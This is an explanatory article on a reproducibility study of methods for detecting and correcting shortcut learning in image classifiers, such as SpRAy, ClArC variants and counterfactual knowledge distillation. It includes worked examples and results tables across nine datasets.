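In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) tested SpRAy on image datasets with known shortcuts, then compared correction methods on the same datasets.

| Dataset | What the model should use | Shortcut | SpRAy labels usable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | Brightness of a small square | Brightness of the background | Yes, both versions |
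| CelebA Smiling | Whether a person is smiling | Opacity of a watermark | Symmetric only |
| CelebA Blond | Hair colour | Gender | No |
| Camelyon17 | Signs of breast cancer in tissue | Colour cast from the hospital's equipment | Asymmetric only |
| Follicles | Layers of cells around an ovarian follicle | Size of the follicle | Yes |

Every dataset except Follicles had two versions, for a total of nine. In a symmetric version, 98% of one class had one value of the shortcut, and 98% of the other class had the opposite value. For example, nearly all smiling faces had a bold watermark, and nearly all other faces had a faint one. In an asymmetric version, one class was evenly split between the two values, and 98% of the other class had the same value.

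Each of these eight versions had 800 training images and 200 validation images, which developers use to choose between models. Each minority group, such as smiling faces with a faint watermark, had only eight training images and two validation images. Follicles was a real medical dataset of 1,507 images, and its smallest group had 93 training images.

SpRAy worked well on Squares, where the shortcut was simple and obvious. On symmetric CelebA Smiling, it assigned 30 non-smiling faces to the bold-watermark group, but only six of them belonged there. It gave no usable labels for four of the nine versions.

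Even the successes took a lot of work. Automatic clustering rarely produced usable labels, so Delzer and Bender plotted the heatmaps as points and marked the clusters by hand. They also tried many settings and knew which shortcut they were looking for. They doubted that someone who didn't know the shortcut could have got the same results.

Some of the failures might have been useful to a developer looking for unknown faults. On Camelyon17, SpRAy grouped images with a black bar, and the bar appeared only in images of healthy tissue. On CelebA Blond, it often grouped faces by background colour. Delzer and Bender needed labels for the shortcuts they had chosen, so these groups did not help them. They did not test whether the models relied on the black bar or the background.

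### Penalties for using the wrong features

A developer who knows about a shortcut can delete the affected images and retrain the model, but Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020) point out in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* that this also discards useful information, and that retraining a large model can be very expensive. A later survey by Weber and colleagues, *Beyond Explaining*, classifies the alternatives by the stage of training at which they use an explanation. Some change the training data, for example, and others change the objective, the quantity that training minimises.

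Right for the Right Reasons, a method by Ross and colleagues, changes the objective. A person marks the parts of each image that should not matter, and training penalises any attribution to them. In simplified form, the objective is

$$L = L_{\text{answer}} + \lambda \sum_i m_i R_i^2$$

where $L_{\text{answer}}$ measures errors in the model's answers, $R_i$ is the attribution to pixel $i$, and $m_i$ is 1 for forbidden pixels and 0 for all others. The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The original method uses gradients as attributions.

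Suppose every horse picture in the training data has a horse shape $x_1 = 1$ and a tag $x_2 = 1$. The models $0.2x_1 + 0.8x_2$ and $x_1$ both give these pictures a score of 1, so the data give no reason to choose between them. If the tag is forbidden and $\lambda = 0.5$, the penalty is $0.5 \times 0.8^2 = 0.32$ for the first model and zero for the second. Training therefore favours the second model, which uses only the horse shape. The attribution makes it possible to apply a person's knowledge that copyright tags have nothing to do with horses.

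Contextual Decomposition Explanation Penalization (CDEP), by Rieger and colleagues, adds the same kind of penalty but uses a different explanation method. For instance, a doctor could use it to mark a coloured plaster beside a skin lesion as irrelevant.

Anders and colleagues warn that such penalties do not guarantee a correction, because a model's attributions can change while its predictions stay the same. For example, the function $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ is flat at $x = 2$, so its gradient penalty there is zero. But if $x$ measures the strength of a tag, removing the tag still lowers the output from 1 to 0. A developer therefore has to check a correction by editing the images, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the horses.

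### Removing a shortcut from the activations

Anders and colleagues proposed another approach, Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC), which works on activations inside the network. Like TCAV, it first finds a direction $v$ that represents the shortcut. One way is to use the difference in means between images of the same class with and without the shortcut. The projective version, P-ClArC, then replaces every activation $a$ with

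$$a' = a - v\,\bigl(v \cdot (a - z)\bigr)$$

where $v$ has length 1 and $z$ is the average activation of images without the shortcut. All images then have the same value along $v$, so the later layers cannot use it to tell them apart.

Suppose the first of two neurons detects horses, the second detects tags, and a picture with a tag has the activation $(3, 5)$. If $v = (0, 1)$ and $z = (2.5, 1)$, the result is $(3, 1)$. The evidence for a horse is unchanged, and the tag signal has fallen to its normal level. But if the developer estimates the direction badly and uses $v = (0.6, 0.8)$, the result is $(0.9, 2.2)$, which removes most of the evidence for a horse and still leaves some of the tag signal.

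The method therefore works best when the shortcut and the proper features have separate directions. It also changes the activations for every class, although a feature that is a shortcut for one class may be legitimate evidence for another.

Other versions use the same direction differently. Augmentative ClArC adds the shortcut to every image's activation so that it no longer indicates a class, then retrains the later layers to stop relying on it. Right Reason ClArC (RR-ClArC) leaves the activations unchanged and penalises the model if its output changes along $v$.

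### Adding counterfactual images

Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) changes the training data. A program alters each image just enough to change the model's answer, while trying to keep the image realistic. An expert then decides which class the altered image really belongs to.

For example, a model may classify a face as "not smiling" and change its answer to "smiling" when the program makes the watermark bolder. The expert sees that the person is still not smiling, so CFKD adds the image to the training data with the label "not smiling". This gives the model an example of an unsmiling face with a bold watermark, which was rare in the original data. If the program had changed the mouth into a smile, the expert would have agreed with the new answer and CFKD would have discarded the image.

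The expert only needs to know how to classify the images, not what the shortcut is. CFKD can also work when the original data contain no examples of a minority group. P-ClArC and RR-ClArC need at least one class that has images both with and without the shortcut.

### The comparison on nine datasets

Delzer and Bender trained an ordinary network for each dataset version and then tried to correct it with P-ClArC, RR-ClArC and CFKD. They compared these with two methods that use no explanations. Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) retrains only the last layer, using equal numbers of images from each group. Group Distributionally Robust Optimisation (Group DRO) gives more weight during training to the groups with the largest errors.

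The main measure was average group accuracy, which counts each group equally regardless of size. Each dataset had four groups, one for every combination of class and shortcut value. The table gives the results in per cent on new images. All the methods except CFKD received the true group labels.

| Dataset version | Uncorrected | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
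| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 94.5 | 79.6 | 78.6 | 61.3 | 52.1 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 91.5 | 92.4 | 85.2 | 77.1 | 73.9 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 79.6 | 68.7 | 65.9 | 56.3 | 57.5 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 | 86.6 | 80.5 | 65.6 | 64.0 | 58.2 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 | 79.1 | 74.5 | 74.4 | 73.0 | 73.1 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 | 87.2 | 78.6 | 77.1 | 77.2 | 76.9 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 | 78.7 | 81.3 | 72.1 | 72.6 | 63.2 |
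| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | 75.4 | 75.1 | 81.5 | 81.0 | 81.8 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 83.9 | 79.8 | 76.6 | 79.2 | 82.7 |

The uncorrected models show that ordinary validation can be misleading. The model for symmetric Camelyon17 classified 99.0% of its validation images correctly but only 55.3% of balanced test images. A model that used only the colour cast would score 98% and 50%.

CFKD performed best on six of the nine versions. It averaged 84.1% across all nine, compared with 64.7% without correction, 68.8% for DFR, 71.3% for Group DRO, 75.2% for P-ClArC and 78.9% for RR-ClArC.

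Most of CFKD's advantage came from the squares and faces. On the three medical versions, it averaged 79.3%, compared with 77.6% for Group DRO. On asymmetric Camelyon17, CFKD did not improve average group accuracy and lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%, while Group DRO raised it to 75.6%. Delzer and Bender examined the counterfactual images for this dataset but could not work out what had gone wrong.

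The study's design also favoured CFKD. The "expert" was another model that Delzer and Bender had trained on data without the shortcut, so CFKD benefited indirectly from data that the other methods never received. A human expert might be slower or make different mistakes. Bender co-invented CFKD, and both researchers had already published work on it, so the test is not independent.

DFR was at a particular disadvantage because its inventors recommend retraining the last layer on images the model has not seen, whereas Delzer and Bender used images from the original training set so that every method had the same data. For most versions this meant only 32 images, and the uncorrected model usually classified all of them correctly, which left DFR almost no errors to learn from. On Follicles, DFR had 372 images and improved accuracy by 10.2 points, close to CFKD's 11.4.

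Small differences in the table may be due to chance. Two validation images per minority group are too few to choose reliably between models, because one mistake changes average group accuracy by 12.5 points. On symmetric Squares, RR-ClArC scored 79.6% with the true group labels and 86.8% with SpRAy labels, although the two sets of labels were almost identical.

### What the explanation adds

Once developers know about a shortcut, they may not need an explanation to correct it. They could crop the copyright tags from the horse pictures or add tags to every class, and they could change the padding in the aeroplane pictures. In these cases, the explanation mainly helps developers find the problem.

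When ClArC is given the true group labels, it calculates its direction from them and does not need heatmaps. Its better average results than the methods without explanations therefore show that it made good use of the labels, not that heatmaps helped. Heatmaps contribute when SpRAy supplies the labels. On the five versions where SpRAy could supply them, P-ClArC averaged 74.3% and RR-ClArC 75.8%, compared with 63.7% for the uncorrected models. But inaccurate labels can do harm. On Follicles, RR-ClArC with SpRAy labels scored 68.8%, worse than no correction.

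CFKD depends more directly on explanations, because the counterfactual images become training data. It also requires a lot of an expert's time. Delzer and Bender generated four counterfactuals for each training and validation image, or about 4,000 for a set of 1,000 images. The expert might instead use that time to find and label new images from the minority groups, but the study did not compare these options. Earlier experiments showed that DFR and Group DRO can work well with several hundred minority images, so collecting more data is a serious alternative.

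The case for CFKD is strongest when real images from the minority groups are hard to obtain, as with a rare disease, and an expert can reliably judge the altered images. Even then, developers need some real images from those groups to check the correction. Without a balanced test set, Delzer and Bender would not have known that CFKD had failed on asymmetric Camelyon17. With 100 test images in a group, the margin of error for that group's accuracy can reach 10 percentage points.
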